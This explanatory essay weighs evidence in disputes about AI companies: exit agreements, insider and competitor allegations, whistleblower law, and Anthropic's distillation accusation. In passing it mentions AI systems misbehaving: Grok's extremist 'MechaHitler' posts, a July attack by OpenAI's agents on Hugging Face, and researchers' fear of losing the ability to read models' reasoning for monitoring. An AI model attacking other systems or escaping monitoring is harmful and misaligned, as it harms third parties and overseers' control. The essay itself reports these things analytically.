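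OpenAI said it would change its paperwork and release former employees from the obligations. The dispute lasted less than two weeks, mainly because the decisive evidence was a document that many people had received and the company could not plausibly disown. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had resigned in April, later wrote that he too had faced a 60-day limit. Vox had already published that detail, so his account is weaker corroboration than it would have been a month earlier.

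In mid-2024 Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, wrote there that Anthropic had also asked some staff to sign non-disparagement agreements and keep them secret. He said he was relying on private information that he could not share, so readers had only his word for what unnamed people had told him. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied on the forum that the company had routinely put such clauses into severance agreements and some contracts outside the United States, and was now removing them. He said that people who had signed were free to say so, and that Anthropic would not enforce the clauses against anyone who raised safety concerns. He denied that the company had ever tied them to vested equity.

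Habryka's claim was therefore largely correct, but Anthropic's practice was milder than OpenAI's on the point that had caused the most anger. McCandlish's admission hurt the company, so it is more credible than his denial. The denial is also fairly credible, because he had just told the people best able to disprove it that they could speak.

### A test in India

In June 2024 Kokotajlo took his criticism of OpenAI to The New York Times. In a passage quoted in Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?*, he accused the company of "recklessly racing" to be first to build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do anything a human can. That is a judgement, and people still disagree about it. He also made a more specific allegation, that Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, had tested an early version of GPT-4 in its Bing search engine in India without the approval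 of the two companies' joint safety board. The board was meant to review new models before release.

He produced no document, and he was repeating what others had told him about the missing approval. Transformer reported that he had given up equity so that he could criticise OpenAI. The company had since promised not to take equity from people like him, so he might in the end lose nothing, but he made the decision when he expected to lose a great deal. That is good evidence that he was sincere, but weaker evidence that his claim about India was true, because he could have been sincerely repeating an office rumour.

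Microsoft spokesman Frank Shaw at first disputed the claim, saying the tests in India had not used GPT-4 or any other OpenAI model. After the article appeared, he acknowledged that Bing had run small tests that mixed in results from an early version of the model that became GPT-4, and that the safety board had not reviewed the tests beforehand.

A company rarely admits such a thing unless it is true, so the admission removes almost all doubt about the test and the missing review. The original denial was specific and came from the company that held the records, so a careful reader might have believed it over a second-hand account from a man who had fallen out with Microsoft's partner. Shaw may have been mistaken rather than dishonest. A press office can answer a journalist in an afternoon, but engineers may need longer to find out which model produced some of the search results in one country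 two years earlier. A specific denial deserves much weight only if there is some sign that somebody has checked, such as a description of the records the company examined.

Microsoft's admission that it skipped a review makes Kokotajlo's other factual claims more credible, particularly those about internal procedure. It does not prove the rest of his case. Skipping a review breaches procedure whether or not the test is dangerous, and a small test of a search engine may have exposed people to little risk. One missed review by Microsoft also does not show that OpenAI was reckless.

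### The letter about Q*

Other insider claims have held up less well. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, then reinstated him after most of the staff threatened to leave. Reuters reported that several staff researchers had written to the board before the dismissal about a powerful discovery that they said could threaten humanity. Reuters linked the warning to a project called Q*, which some people at the company thought might be a breakthrough because it could solve certain mathematical problems. Its unnamed sources described the letter as one of several factors behind the dismissal.

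Reuters had not seen the letter. Its sources were anonymous, so readers could not tell whether the sources had written the letter, read it or only heard of it, or whose side they were on in the quarrel over Altman. A person familiar with the matter told The Verge that the board had never received such a letter. Hundreds of outlets repeated the Reuters story, but this added almost nothing to the evidence.

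The project was real. Altman later called the Q* report an unfortunate leak, and Reuters reported in 2024 that OpenAI had renamed the project Strawberry. That work led to o1, the reasoning model OpenAI released in September 2024. Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and other developers soon built their own. The insiders who thought the research was important were right about that.

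Whether the letter contributed to Altman's dismissal is a separate question. In March 2024 OpenAI published a summary of an outside law firm's investigation, which concluded that the board had not acted because of concerns about product safety or the pace of development. OpenAI had an interest in that conclusion, and Transformer notes a Washington Post report that the investigation gave employees no confidential way to pass on what they knew. Stronger evidence comes from the directors who dismissed Altman and people close to them, who said the reason was that he had misled the board. The directors were criticised for months for acting without a good reason, and a warning about a threat to humanity would have been a strong defence. If the letter had strongly influenced them, they would probably have mentioned it, unless they were bound by confidentiality.

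Nobody can judge whether the warning was right, because it had no date and did not specify, at least in the published account, how the discovery would cause harm. This is common when a leak combines a fact, an explanation and a forecast. Confirmation that Q* existed made the whole story seem more credible, but the existence of a project is very weak evidence of why a board dismissed its chief executive.

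### Kim v. xAI

Devin Kim's lawsuit shows how little can be settled when the only detailed account is the accuser's. Kim joined xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, in 2024 and was soon promoted. In June 2026 he sued xAI and its parent, SpaceX, in a California state court. He alleges that Jimmy Ba, an xAI co-founder who supervised him, dismissed him in September 2025 for pressing for safeguards on the company's chatbot, Grok (Reuters, in Claims Journal, *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns*, 2026). This was just before he was due to present on safety to the company's leaders.

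Other evidence could confirm or refute several statements in the complaint. Financial Express' *Is Grok unsafe?* reports Kim's claim that Ba misrepresented measurements of the model Grok Code 1 to avoid an audit required by European Union rules, and that Musk had to intervene. Kim also says Ba told him that "AI will kill us all anyway" and that he would rather release an unsafe model than one that performed badly. Company records should show which figures xAI prepared for European regulators. Unless somebody else heard the remarks or Ba wrote something similar, the only evidence about them will be the two men's accounts.

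Kim has several reasons to want to be believed. He is seeking damages, and the week before he sued, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that warns about the risks of AI, announced that he was its new president. He filed the suit three days before SpaceX planned to sell shares to the public for the first time, when bad publicity could hurt the defendants most. Kim or his lawyers may have wanted leverage, but the timing is weak evidence about whether his story is true, because someone with a sound claim would have the same reason to choose that week.

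Kim's new job could count for or against his case. The leader of a safety group benefits from having been dismissed for defending safety. But a safety group would also be likely to hire someone who really had defended it, and Kim's views could explain both the arguments at xAI and his later appointment.

In the complaint, Kim speaks well of Musk, saying that he expected proper safety testing and that Ba ignored his instructions. This part of the account is somewhat more credible because someone who only wanted to hurt the defendants would be unlikely to praise the man who controls them. But Kim may also have had tactical reasons to blame Ba. Musk might find it easier to settle a case in which someone else is blamed, and Ba had left the company in February 2026 to return to the University of Toronto.

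In 2025 Grok produced extremist posts in which it called itself "MechaHitler", and xAI apologised, blaming outdated code and manipulation by users. Kim's lawyers say the posts proved him right. The posts support his claim that Grok's safeguards were poor, but xAI could still have dismissed him for another reason. The timing of the dismissal is more relevant. A manager who wanted to stop the presentation would dismiss him just before it, while one who had decided weeks earlier for ordinary reasons would do so only by coincidence. Performance reviews and messages between Ba and the personnel department should show when Ba made the decision and what reasons he gave at the time.

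These reports appeared within two days of the filing, before either company had commented or any court had ruled on the claims. Companies often say nothing about a new lawsuit, especially in the days before a share sale, so their silence was very weak evidence. The defendants' answer in court will be stronger evidence, because they will have to admit or deny the allegations. Even so, a settlement without an admission would add little to what outsiders know about whether the allegations are true.

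### Three dismissals at OpenAI

On 1 October 2026 The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside safety organisation. Common Dreams, a campaigning news site, quoted an immediate response from Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman who had recently proposed a pause in the development of advanced AI: "Looks like they're firing whistleblowers." The Journal's report did not contain enough information to show whether he was right.

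A longer Journal article, republished by the Hindustan Times as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, explains the background. Reasoning models write out their intermediate steps, which researchers can read to see how a model reached a decision. In 2025, before joining OpenAI, Balesni and Korbak led work on a paper arguing that developers should preserve researchers' ability to read these steps. In the summer of 2026, they worried that new designs would remove it. Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist of the nonprofit Redwood Research, had drafted a proposal for companies to avoid such designs. Balesni helped write a similar proposal inside OpenAI and sent Greenblatt a version from which he says he had removed company secrets.

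On 1 September The Information, a news site, published a story about a secret technique in OpenAI's Astra model, and OpenAI opened an investigation into the leak. Its security staff asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones and found that some of them had set their Signal chats with Greenblatt to disappear. A week later OpenAI summoned the three to simultaneous meetings and dismissed them. The two sides agree on most of these events but disagree about what they mean.

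| Disputed point | The researchers' account | OpenAI's account |
|---|---|---|
| Reason for the dismissals | They had raised safety concerns | They broke clear policies on sensitive information |
| Confidential information | They never shared any outside the company | They mishandled it outside established procedures |
| Use of Signal | Korbak calls disappearing messages a basic security practice | Signal was not an approved channel, but its use was not the only reason |
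| Wang's access to an executive's email | She opened one sensitive message by mistake and reported it | The access itself was not the problem |

All three researchers want to clear their names, and may need to in order to find similar work. They could also have a legal claim. OpenAI has reason to want outsiders to believe its version, since being seen to retaliate against safety staff would damage its reputation just as it was trying to reassure the public about runaway agents. It also has a legitimate interest in keeping its model designs from competitors.

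The researchers were better placed to know what they had sent and what managers told them than why OpenAI fired them. The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) quotes Korbak's statement that he was told, orally and without details, that the reason was how he communicated with METR. METR, a nonprofit, was investigating a July attack by OpenAI's agents on the AI company Hugging Face, and Korbak was its main technical contact at OpenAI. He then wrote that he believed the real reason was his safety advocacy. His account of what he was told is testimony, but his belief about the motive is an inference, though one based on some knowledge of the company.

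The three people who make this accusation worked on related problems and wrote a joint letter, so their agreement about the company's motive is only slightly stronger evidence than one person's opinion. Their accounts of what each heard in a separate meeting are more independent, and they differ. Wang says that managers cited the executive's email, while Korbak says they cited METR. The company may have had a different complaint about each of them, or it may have looked for any complaint it could find.

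OpenAI replied on 9 October that its investigation had found a breach of trust beyond anything in the researchers' letter, and that it had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. Its full statement appears in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'*. According to the Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the statement gave no more specific reason for the dismissals. An employer would issue a statement like this whether it was guilty or innocent, so it deserves little weight. In *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, Zvi criticizes the company but accepts that even an employer with good reasons may have legal and practical grounds for withholding them. The lack of detail is therefore only weak evidence of guilt.

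The disappearing messages are weak evidence too. Suppose 90 per cent of people who leaked secrets to Greenblatt would have used the setting, as would 60 per cent of safety researchers who talked to him innocently. The likelihood ratio is then 1.5, which would raise a 20 per cent suspicion of leaking to 27 per cent. Because the setting deleted the chats, the researchers can no longer use them to show that they were careful, as they say they were, and OpenAI may have lost its best evidence if they were not. Other possible evidence includes the version of the proposal that Balesni sent Greenblatt, and the account of Greenblatt himself, who denies leaking confidential information to The Information. Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter* reports that the three also deny being the source of that story.

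Both accounts could be partly true. The researchers might have broken a rule that OpenAI seldom enforced, and managers might have enforced it this time because the researchers were troublesome. Comparing their case with those of other staff would help most. If OpenAI tolerated people on other teams discussing work with outsiders on Signal, the researchers' explanation would become much more likely. If it had dismissed several of those people too, its own explanation would become much more likely. The company says it will continue to forgive mistakes made in good faith, so it is fair to ask how it has treated similar cases.

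Critics pointed to two earlier dismissals. In April 2024 OpenAI dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, who had both worked on its team for controlling very capable AI, for allegedly leaking information, as Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks* reported. Aschenbrenner later said in a friendly interview that the supposed leak was a harmless planning document, and that the company told him he would have received only a warning had he not sent the board a memo about poor security. Zvi and several former employees treated such cases as evidence of a pattern. They do raise the prior probability of retaliation somewhat. But safety researchers talk to outside organisations more than most staff do, so they would make up a large share of those dismissed for leaks even at a company that had no wish to punish critics. The former employees who commented were drawing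 on OpenAI's record, and few, if any, of them could have known what the three researchers had sent to Greenblatt.

Korbak worried that OpenAI would use the dismissals as a pretext to pull back from METR. That fear did not come true, at least in its strongest form. In November, the company signed agreements with METR and three other outside assessors, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Zvi welcomes the agreements in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* but argues that they fall short of Altman's promise to give such assessors the same access as employees. The researchers' warning added to public pressure that may have made it harder for OpenAI to pull back. Readers can learn little from the agreements about why OpenAI dismissed the three.

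Casar and 19 other House Democrats wrote to Altman on 29 October. *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that they asked what the three researchers had shared, with whom, and why this justified dismissal, and requested answers by 13 November. Their letter called the researchers "apparent whistleblowers" but added no independent evidence that they were. Detailed answers could settle more of the dispute than further statements about trust.

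### Who can afford to speak

The exit agreements also affect how to interpret the silence of everyone else. Silence counts for much less against an allegation when contracts discourage witnesses from speaking, as in the earlier example of the engineer's two silent colleagues.

OpenAI's agreement was particularly misleading because people who signed it could not admit that it existed, so outsiders did not know to discount their silence. A secret agreement like this makes a company look better than one whose former staff are free to complain, even if the two behave identically.

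Equity can also keep people quiet even if they never promised to stay silent. Shares in a private company are hard to sell unless the company arranges a sale, so an employer that can exclude someone from the sale has leverage over them for years. A stock market listing weakens that leverage, but other pressures remain, such as the need for references and the small number of companies that do this work.

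Soon after OpenAI's reversal, 13 current and former employees of AI developers published an open letter calling for a "right to warn" about the technology's dangers. Eleven were current or former OpenAI employees. All four who still worked there signed anonymously, as did two who had left. This suggests they feared consequences, but it does not show that OpenAI would have punished them. One named signatory, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, said he had nothing to report about his current or former employers and had signed to support the principle, so counting the signatures as 13 allegations would be a mistake.

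The letter asked companies not to punish staff who publicly disclosed confidential information about risks after other channels had failed. Joshua Achiam, who then worked at OpenAI, objected that this would let safety staff disclose secrets on their own judgement, and that some disclosures could be dangerous. He also warned that product teams would stop inviting safety staff to meetings. If he was right, giving staff a stronger right to speak could mean that future accusers know less. Achiam worked for the company under criticism, but the 2026 dispute over who could talk to Greenblatt shows that the problem is real.

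American law gives these people only partial protection. LawAI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation*, written before California passed SB 53, describes the legal position that Kim and the others inherited. The most important statute was section 1102.5 of the California Labor Code, which forbids employers to retaliate against staff who report a violation of any law to the government or within the company. It does not cover warnings about dangers that are legal. Kim's lawyers therefore needed to connect his complaints to the law, which may explain why they wrote that xAI's neglect of safety "virtually guaranteed" unlawful acts. Kim may not have used those words at work.

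SB 53 has since added protection for warnings about some dangers that break no law. An AI developer may not punish certain employees for reporting a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety arising from a catastrophic risk, or bar them by contract from reporting it. The same protection covers reports of breaches of the act, including some failures to follow the developer's published safety framework. If an employee sues and shows that a protected report contributed to the punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way without the report. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for such reports.

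The protection is narrow in several respects:

- It covers employees whose job includes assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer elsewhere in the company who stumbles on a problem may have to rely on the older law.
- A catastrophic risk means one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident and in one of a few listed ways.
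- The employee must report to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, or someone inside the company with authority over the employee or the power to investigate. Telling a journalist or a nonprofit does not count.

LawAI had criticised a draft of the bill for making it too hard for employees to qualify for protection, and compared it with an Illinois law that protects any employee who believes in good faith that the employer's conduct poses a substantial and specific danger to the public. California's final version lowered the casualty threshold from the draft's 100 but kept a demanding standard.

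The last restriction matters most for the three OpenAI researchers. If they warned managers or a board member that the company was losing the ability to monitor its models, SB 53 might protect those warnings. It would not protect messages to Greenblatt, however important their subject. Federal law would not help much either. Since 2016 it has protected people who disclose a trade secret in confidence to an official or a lawyer, but only to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. If the three shared OpenAI's secrets with an outside group, the company could therefore have lawfully dismissed them for it, even if the secrets revealed a serious danger. A court ruling in OpenAI's favour would not show that their safety concerns were wrong.

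Broad confidentiality agreements also deter employees from speaking. LawAI notes that courts sometimes refuse to enforce them against genuine whistleblowers, but an employee cannot know in advance whether a court will do so. Someone who has seen one worrying test result may have to work out whether it concerns a catastrophic risk, whether their job qualifies for protection, and whom they can legally tell. Many people would say nothing, including some whose concerns were justified. Those who do speak are more likely to have savings, another job or unusually strong convictions, which also makes them easier to portray as disgruntled or partisan.

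## Competitors' allegations in court and in public

Competitors can speak more freely than former employees because they have not promised the company they accuse that they will stay silent, and they can afford lawyers and investigators. How much their commercial interest should count against them depends on who else can check the evidence. Anyone could check the complaint that xAI had released its Grok 4 model without a system card. In Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, a court could make both sides hand over documents and answer questions under oath. When Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of copying its Claude models, only Anthropic had the records.

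### Grok 4 and the missing system card

xAI released Grok 4 on 9 July 2025, a day after Grok's "MechaHitler" posts, and published no system card with it. The following week Boaz Barak, a Harvard computer scientist on leave to work on safety at OpenAI, wrote on the social network X that xAI had handled safety in a "completely irresponsible" way. He added that he had been reluctant to comment because he worked for a competitor. Samuel Marks, a safety researcher at Anthropic, called xAI's failure to publish a safety report "reckless".

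Anyone could check Barak and Marks's factual claim that the card was missing by looking for it, so accepting the claim didn't require trusting them. Their jobs probably explain why they noticed so soon, since people who work on such reports know when one should appear. The evidence would have been just as good if someone with no connection to the industry had pointed out the gap.

The critics' jobs matter more when their claim goes beyond what the public could see. Marks wrote that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google at least did something to assess safety before a release and to record the findings, and that xAI did not. But a company can run tests and keep the results to itself. Suppose a reader put the chance that xAI had not tested Grok 4 properly at 30 per cent. If 95 per cent of companies that skip such tests publish no card at release, and 20 per cent of companies that run them publish none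 either, the missing card raises the reader's estimate to 67 per cent. That justifies suspicion but falls well short of showing that xAI ran no tests.

Dan Hendrycks, who advised xAI on safety and directed the Center for AI Safety, replied that the company had tested Grok 4 for dangerous capabilities. He was in a position to know, but he had an interest in saying so and gave no results. xAI then published a model card (also called a system card) dated 20 August. It covered, among other things, the model's knowledge of subjects useful for building biological or chemical weapons. The card supports Hendrycks's statement that xAI had run such tests. It is weaker evidence that xAI had finished them before releasing the model, because it came six weeks after the release.

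xAI's defenders could also point to the critics' own employers. OpenAI had released deep research, a tool that searches the web and writes reports, on 2 February 2025 and published its system card more than three weeks later. In April it released GPT-4.1 with no system card at all, on the ground that the model was not at the frontier. The charge fits Anthropic less well, because it published a card for Claude Opus 4 on the day of the model's release in May. Marks had already conceded that the release practices of all three companies he praised had problems. That concession went slightly against his employer's interest and makes his comparison a little more credible.

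The countercharge about OpenAI's own lapses doesn't rebut the factual claim, because those lapses don't change what xAI published in July. They do matter to whether xAI was "irresponsible", because that judgement needs a standard of comparison. If the standard is what leading developers normally do, OpenAI's record shows that normal practice was looser than Barak's criticism might suggest. xAI's lapse then looks like a longer delay than OpenAI's, on a more important model. If the standard is how much caution the danger warrants, both companies may have fallen short.

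Rivalry also affects which lapses the public hears about. Barak had less reason to write a similar post about GPT-4.1, and someone who learns about missing cards only from competitors will get a distorted picture of the industry. Anyone can easily correct this by listing release dates and publication dates for every company, since both are public. No American law required xAI to publish a card in July 2025. Since January 2026, SB 53 has required developers of frontier models to publish a report by the time they release a new model, so the same complaint today could be an accusation of breaking the law.

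### Musk's case against OpenAI

Musk helped found OpenAI as a nonprofit in 2015 and gave it about $38 million. He left in 2018, started xAI in 2023, and in February 2024 sued OpenAI, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman. According to *Musk loses case against OpenAI* (Gold and Delouya, 2026), he alleged that they "stole a charity" by moving to a structure with a for-profit arm. He also alleged that Microsoft had helped them through its investments. He wanted the court to award more than $130 billion to OpenAI's nonprofit arm, remove Altman and Brockman, and undo the restructuring.

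OpenAI's lawyers answered that Musk had attached no such condition to his donations. They said he had pushed for a for-profit company, tried to control it, and left when he failed. Musk asked for any damages to go to the nonprofit, so he would not have received them. But he still had a great deal to gain, because breaking up the restructured company would have crippled xAI's best-known competitor.

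The lawsuit gave Musk the power to demand evidence, which a critic on social media lacks. OpenAI had the same power and also used it on nonprofits that had criticised the company. The jury saw hundreds of pages of private emails, text messages and meeting notes, as well as Brockman's diaries. Some of the material hurt Musk. Gold and Delouya mention texts in which he and Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, discussed buying OpenAI together. Under cross-examination on 30 April 2026, Musk was asked whether xAI had trained Grok on the outputs of OpenAI's models. He first called this a general practice among AI companies, then answered "Partly". Two well-funded opponents had each looked for information that the other would rather have kept quiet. Milgrom and Roberts expect even a trusting audience to learn most in this situation.

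Some of the evidence that drew attention was uninformative. Fortune (2026) describes a text exchange from November 2023, when Altman was trying to return after the board had dismissed him. He asked Mira Murati, a senior OpenAI executive, whether things were moving in a good or bad direction, and she replied, "Sam this is very bad." The message is genuine, and people shared it widely as a joke. But Murati could have sent it whether or not Altman had been honest with the board, so it is almost no evidence about his candour.

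The trial was also a poor place to settle arguments about safety. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers ruled that whether AI threatens human survival was outside the trial's scope. The legal questions were what the founders had promised about the nonprofit and when Musk had learned that they were departing from it.

#### How the case ended

On 18 May 2026 a nine-person jury unanimously found that Musk had sued too late. The jury's role was advisory, and the judge adopted its finding at once. Tom's Hardware's *Jury throws out Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* explains that California law allows three years to bring a claim about a charitable trust and two years for unjust enrichment (an unfair gain at someone else's expense). Musk testified that he had believed Altman's reassurances until Microsoft invested $10 billion in 2023. OpenAI's lawyers said he had known about plans for a for-profit company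 since at least 2017. The jury found that by 2021 he already knew about the conduct he was suing over.

The jury therefore never decided whether Altman and Brockman had betrayed the nonprofit's mission. If Musk had known the facts for long enough, it would have reached the same verdict whether they had broken a promise or never made one. The verdict is almost no evidence for or against the central allegation (its likelihood ratio is close to 1).

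Both sides claimed more than the verdict supports. William Savitt, a lawyer for OpenAI, said the finding confirmed that the suit was a "hypocritical attempt to sabotage a competitor", but a competitor can sue late, and for selfish reasons, over a real wrong. CBS News' *Jury unanimously dismisses Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* quotes Musk's reply that the judge and jury had ruled only on a "calendar technicality". He was right that they had not ruled on the merits, but he also said there was "no question" that Altman and Brockman had stolen a charity, which the verdict does not support.

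Nine jurors heard three weeks of evidence and rejected Musk's account of when he had understood what was happening. Readers can reasonably put less trust in his recollection of other conversations from those years, though they have no reason to discount the emails and notes. Musk said he would appeal. Lawyers quoted in Gulf News' *Statute of limitations* (2026) thought he was unlikely to succeed, because courts seldom overturn a jury's findings of fact.

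In June 2026 a San Francisco judge dismissed another suit from Musk's side, in which xAI claimed that OpenAI had obtained xAI's trade secrets through Xuechen Li, an engineer who had left xAI. According to South China Morning Post's *US judge dismisses Musk’s xAI trade secret lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026), she said that xAI had failed to show that OpenAI induced Li to steal anything. This counts against the allegation about OpenAI, because xAI would have presented good evidence of inducement if it had any. The dismissal does not settle what Li did. Headlines about both cases said that Musk had lost, but only the judge in the trade secrets case examined the support for the accusation.

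### Sutskever's memo about Altman

The most detailed evidence about Altman's honesty came from Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder who was its chief scientist and a board member in 2023. After he described his concerns to the board's independent directors, Adam D'Angelo, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, they asked him for supporting material, and that autumn he wrote them a 52-page memo. On the first page, he accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying", of undermining his executives and of setting them against one another. Sutskever thought the board should dismiss Altman.

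He did not send the memo to Altman because he feared Altman would find a way to make the discussions with the directors "disappear". He sent the memo as a disappearing email because he worried about leaks. He also wrote a critical memo about Brockman. The board dismissed Altman that November.

On 1 October 2025, lawyers in Musk's case questioned Sutskever under oath. He said he had been "pretty careful" with the memo and that most or all of its screenshots had come from Murati, who was chief technology officer when he wrote it. OpenAI's lawyer then went through the memo section by section and asked how he knew the things he had written.

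| What the memo alleged | Where Sutskever got it | What he did to check |
|---|---|---|
| Altman lied to Murati about what Jason Kwon thought of a safety review | Murati | He did not speak to Kwon |
| Altman had to leave an earlier job for similar behaviour | Murati, who was repeating what she said another executive, Brad Lightcap, had told her | He did not ask Lightcap |
| Altman set Murati and Daniela Amodei, a former colleague, against each other | Murati | His testimony mentions no check |
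| Altman subtly retaliated after Murati gave him critical feedback | Murati's material, including her written review of Altman | He did not ask Diane Yoon, whom the memo placed at some of their meetings |
| Altman told Sutskever and Jakub Pachocki, another researcher, conflicting things about how he would run the company | Partly his own experience | He was one of the two people involved |

When the lawyer asked why he had not approached the people he named, Sutskever said that it had not occurred to him and that he had fully believed Murati. He had suggested in the memo that the directors might talk to certain colleagues, but he did not know whether they did.

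The safety review in the table concerned GPT-4 Turbo, which OpenAI released in November 2023, and the safety board whose approval Microsoft had failed to get for its test in India. In 2025 Sutskever did not know whether the board had reviewed the model, or whether Altman had been for or against a review. He told the lawyer that he had thought he knew in 2023, but only second-hand. Kwon could have quickly told Sutskever what he had said to Altman, and the company's records would have shown whether the board had reviewed the model.

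Sutskever did not withdraw the memo. He said he had learned no facts that changed his view, but had learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge for matters like this". He thought second-hand knowledge could be very useful as "an invitation for further investigation". He also called the process that led to Altman's removal rushed and attributed this to the board's inexperience. When he testified at the trial in May 2026, he still described Altman's conduct as "not conducive to any grand goal", including the creation of safe AI.

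The deposition shows that the allegations had fewer independent sources than it appeared. Readers of the memo might have seen a senior scientist, dozens of screenshots and several episodes involving different people, but much of this came from one executive, Murati. Sutskever testified that he and Murati had discussed removing Altman "for a long time", so his agreement with her was not independent either. The directors may have added to the impression of several witnesses. According to Fortune, Toner testified that a starting point for the decision was when Sutskever came to confide his concerns. She and McCauley knew first-hand their own reasons and dealings with Altman, but they were no better placed than Sutskever to say what Altman had told Murati in private.

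Murati, however, knew first-hand what Altman said to her, and she could compare any claim he made about Kwon's opinion with what Kwon told her. Her account deserves the weight of one well-placed witness with some documents, and whatever Sutskever saw himself adds to it. Together, this evidence could persuade a reader that Altman had misled colleagues, though it is much less than 52 pages and three directors suggest. Murati also had an interest, since the board made her interim chief executive when it removed Altman.

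Sutskever had conflicting interests. In 2023 he had been considering Altman's removal for at least a year and waiting for a board whose majority was not obviously friendly to Altman. Someone in that position may believe damaging stories too readily, which is different from inventing them and fits his later admission that he had not checked the stories. By 2025 he was running a rival developer, Safe Superintelligence, but he still had a financial interest in OpenAI that had grown since he left, and he thought OpenAI was probably paying his lawyers. His admission may have suited OpenAI, but it was embarrassing for him, so he had little reason to make it if it was false. His refusal to retract his opinion of Altman was unwelcome to OpenAI.

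OpenAI's lawyer also asked about links between the directors and Anthropic. Sutskever recalled that Toner had published an article in October 2023 that praised Anthropic, and that in the days after the dismissal the directors briefly discussed a merger with it. He did not know which side had approached the other. The merger talks are weak evidence that the directors acted to help a competitor, as these questions may suggest, because the proposal came a day or two after the dismissal, when OpenAI had just lost both Altman and Brockman and any board might have looked elsewhere for leaders. The talks also provide no evidence about whether Altman had told the truth.

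Musk's rivalry with OpenAI explains why this deposition took place, but it has little bearing on what Sutskever said in it. Musk's lawyer brought out the accusations in the memo, and OpenAI's lawyer brought out how few of them Sutskever had checked. Either lawyer's questioning alone would have given a misleading picture.

### Anthropic's accusation of copying

On 23 February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) says they did so to train their own models on Claude's answers. This technique, distillation, gives a weaker model some of a stronger one's abilities for much less than it would cost to develop them. Developers routinely distil their own models to make cheaper versions, but Anthropic's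 terms forbid customers to distil Claude, and the company does not sell Claude in China.

| Developer | Exchanges with Claude | How Anthropic says it identified the developer |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | More than 150,000 | Details attached to the requests led to specific researchers |
| Moonshot AI | More than 3.4 million | Details attached to the requests matched the public profiles of senior staff |
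| MiniMax | More than 13 million | Request details and technical infrastructure, with timing that fitted its public product plans |

The best-known company on the list, DeepSeek, accounted for only about 1 per cent of the exchanges. Anthropic says DeepSeek asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind finished answers and to produce uncontroversial replies to questions that are politically sensitive in China. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

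Anthropic had clear reasons to want people to believe this. It competes with these developers, whose models are often cheaper, and it supports American restrictions on the sale of advanced chips to China. Liu (2026) explains in *Are China's 'AI tigers' cheating?* that DeepSeek's success with limited computing power had led some people to conclude that the restrictions were failing. Anthropic argued that the copying showed the restrictions were working, because the developers had relied on American models and needed advanced chips to copy them on such a scale.

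#### What the logs could show

Only Anthropic had the logs, and it published a description of them instead of the logs themselves, so outsiders could not examine the account details, repeat the analysis or look for innocent explanations. The sample prompt in its post only approximates the real ones.

Anthropic's interests affect some parts of the accusation more than others. Its statement that large numbers of fake accounts were sending unusual traffic is fairly credible. Any company that sells access to a model looks for such accounts, whoever is behind them, and admitting how many had got through was slightly embarrassing for Anthropic. The company also said it was sharing technical details with other developers, cloud companies and the authorities, who might have noticed if it had made the campaign up. Rivalry probably affected Anthropic's decision to publish this part of the claim more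 than its accuracy.

Establishing who controlled the accounts is harder. Anthropic says the developers bought access through resellers, one of which ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed requests used for copying with those from unrelated customers. An analyst had to decide which exchanges belonged to which developer, and analysts who expect to find a competitor may assign too many to it. Matches with named researchers would be good evidence, but outsiders cannot see how close the matches were. A researcher could also have used Claude for private work, although that would not explain millions of coordinated requests.

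The logs cannot show what happened to Claude's answers afterwards. DeepSeek might have trained on its 150,000 exchanges, or used some of them to compare Claude with its own model, as developers routinely do. The types of request that Anthropic describes make training the more natural explanation. But its statement that the Chinese developers' rapid advances "depend in significant part" on American models goes much further. Testing it would require knowing what else those developers trained on and how well their models would have performed without Claude. Anthropic knew neither, and this claim mattered most to its argument about chips. Readers should therefore discount it for motive more heavily than they discount the count of accounts.

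Whether the conduct was wrong depends partly on standards, as it did with Grok 4. Musk's answer, "Partly", shows that at least one American developer had also trained on a competitor's outputs, which makes it harder to present distillation itself as a specifically Chinese offence. This doesn't excuse fake accounts, which Anthropic's terms would forbid even if every developer used them.

#### The replies

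Liu asked all three companies for comment and reported no reply from any of them. The Chinese government has answered more often. After an American official accused Moonshot of copying Anthropic's Fable model to build Kimi K3, released in July 2026, China's Ministry of Commerce responded in *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*. It rejected the idea that Chinese companies had distilled American models and argued that distillation was widespread in both countries. The second claim makes the first a little less convincing, though both could be true, since distillation could be common without these companies having used it on these models.

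In September the foreign ministry dismissed a later version of the charge as unfounded. The Next Web's *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears* notes that the ministry addressed none of the details about individual companies. A government would probably deny such a charge whether or not it was true, and it may not know what the companies did.

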